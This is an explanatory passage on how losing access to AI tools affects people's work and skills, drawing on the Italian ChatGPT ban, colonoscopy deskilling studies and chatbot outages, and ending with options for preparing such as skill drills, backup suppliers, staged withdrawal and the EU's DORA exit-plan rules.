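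Many Italians may not have lost ChatGPT for long. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) and in use of Tor. VPNs can make a user appear to be in another country, and Tor hides a user's location. If people got around the ban, these studies understate the effect of a complete loss. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completed code as they typed. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects that used only programming languages Copilot fully supported, and by 8.5% in projects that used only other languages. The difference could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that Copilot filled the gap.

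Financial analysts may have found the ban harder to avoid, since many companies prohibit VPNs on their networks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied 177 analysts, about a third of them based in Italy, who covered 112 Italian companies. It compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who followed the same company in the same month, so news about the company should have affected both groups. During the ban, the analysts in Italy were 10.9% less likely to issue any forecast for a company in a given month. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted, which makes it more likely that losing ChatGPT was the cause.

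But having AI doesn't always make analysts more accurate. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports that forecast errors rose by 59% after analysts adopted an AI tool from the data company FactSet. Analysts could do worse both when they adopt AI and when they suddenly lose it if each change disrupts how they work, but the findings on adoption and loss involve different tools and analysts.

The ban also seems to have worried investors. Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to AI fell by about 9% relative to less exposed companies, after adjusting for how similar European companies performed. A month without ChatGPT could hardly have cost the companies that much, and their shares showed no clear recovery in the two months after access returned. The researchers suggest that investors may have feared more regulation.

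None of this shows that Italians had lost skills. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, and a person who works more slowly without it may just be back to her old speed. To detect skill loss, researchers need to compare people's unaided work before and after they started using AI.

### Do doctors get worse at working without AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the video. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this an early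 signal that doctors may detect less without AI after using it routinely.

The study covered 1,443 unaided procedures, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to AI. If doctors tended to use it for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The season or other changes at the centers could also have contributed to the fall. These doctors hadn't lost AI altogether, so the study doesn't show how quickly they would have adapted if they had.

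Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
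| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors performed about as well after AI as before it, though some did few procedures in the last phase, one as few as 14. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly either, but the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing detectable from the AI, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

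AI may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

### When a chatbot goes down

An outage cuts off all of a chatbot's users at once, usually for hours rather than weeks. That is too short to study how people recover lost skills, but it can show whether the chatbot had been making them act alike. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He uses unexpected ChatGPT outages to study small investors. If their trades become less alike whenever ChatGPT is down, shared advice was probably part of what had made them similar. The paper concludes that generative AI turns individual errors, which would otherwise largely cancel out, into a risk for the whole market. It calls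 this "GenAI-induced herding," although the cause it gives, many people using one central system, doesn't require them to imitate each other.

*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and describes users who depended on the chatbot emotionally as well as for practical tasks. People who post about an outage are probably more dependent than most users, so their posts can't show how common their reactions are.

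### Preparing to lose an AI

There is little direct evidence on how much it helps to prepare for losing an AI, so much of the case for preparing rests on reasoning and on research about other technologies.

Regular practice is the most obvious protection against skill loss. Meng and Chen propose quarterly AI "fire drills" and tests of whether staff can override a system. In one version of their model, people gradually forget what they know but also learn from each case they judge themselves. If a handler does a fifth of her work without AI, the precision of her judgment eventually settles at a fifth of what full practice would give, and her typical error is about 2.2 times as large. This suggests that occasional drills wouldn't preserve much skill. In their simulation, limiting the weight on AI to 0.7 reduced market volatility by 26%, but that result depends on their assumed rate of skill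 loss.

Skills fade at different rates. In a 2014 study that Meng and Chen cite, Casner and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator without their usual automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. If claims work is similar, handlers should practice deciding difficult cases rather than looking up clauses, which they probably won't forget how to do.

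A company also needs to know whether its old method can handle all the work. The insurer could switch the assistant off for a day without warning and count how many questions staff answer correctly. In the example, they would answer 120 of the day's 200. A one-day test can still understate the difficulty of a long outage, because unanswered questions accumulate. At 80 a day, a ban lasting 20 working days would leave a backlog of 1,600. If the assistant then returned and the office could answer 240 questions a day, clearing the backlog would take another 40 working days, because 200 new questions would still arrive each day.

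A second AI supplier can keep work going when only the first is unavailable. Italy's ban on ChatGPT left Copilot running, and the US government's order against Anthropic didn't apply to its rivals. But a backup has to do the same job. Copilot completed code, while programmers could also ask ChatGPT to explain an error or plan a project. A backup that runs on the same model may fail at the same time, and even a separate model may share the first one's errors. Switching suppliers also doesn't maintain people's ability to work without AI.

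If a company has time, it can withdraw an AI in stages. The insurer might take the assistant away from ten handlers first, measure how far they fall behind, and hire or retrain people before the others lose it. It could also stop using the assistant for floods immediately but keep it for burst pipes. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude, which allowed for such planning, whereas Italian users had no notice. A slow withdrawal is a bad idea if the AI is making dangerous mistakes, since some people would keep relying on it.

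Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must document, test and periodically review these plans. They must also identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. Their contracts must include a transition period in which the original supplier keeps providing the service.

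These rules apply to technology services in general, so they cover an AI assistant only if it supports an important enough function. They also suit an orderly change of supplier better than a sudden loss, because a contract can't keep a service running if the system has failed or a government has banned it. An insurer could probably satisfy the rules by planning to move to another AI, without keeping enough people who can do the work themselves. A plan that would work for one insurer may also fail if a hundred insurers lose the same assistant on the same day and all turn to the same backup.
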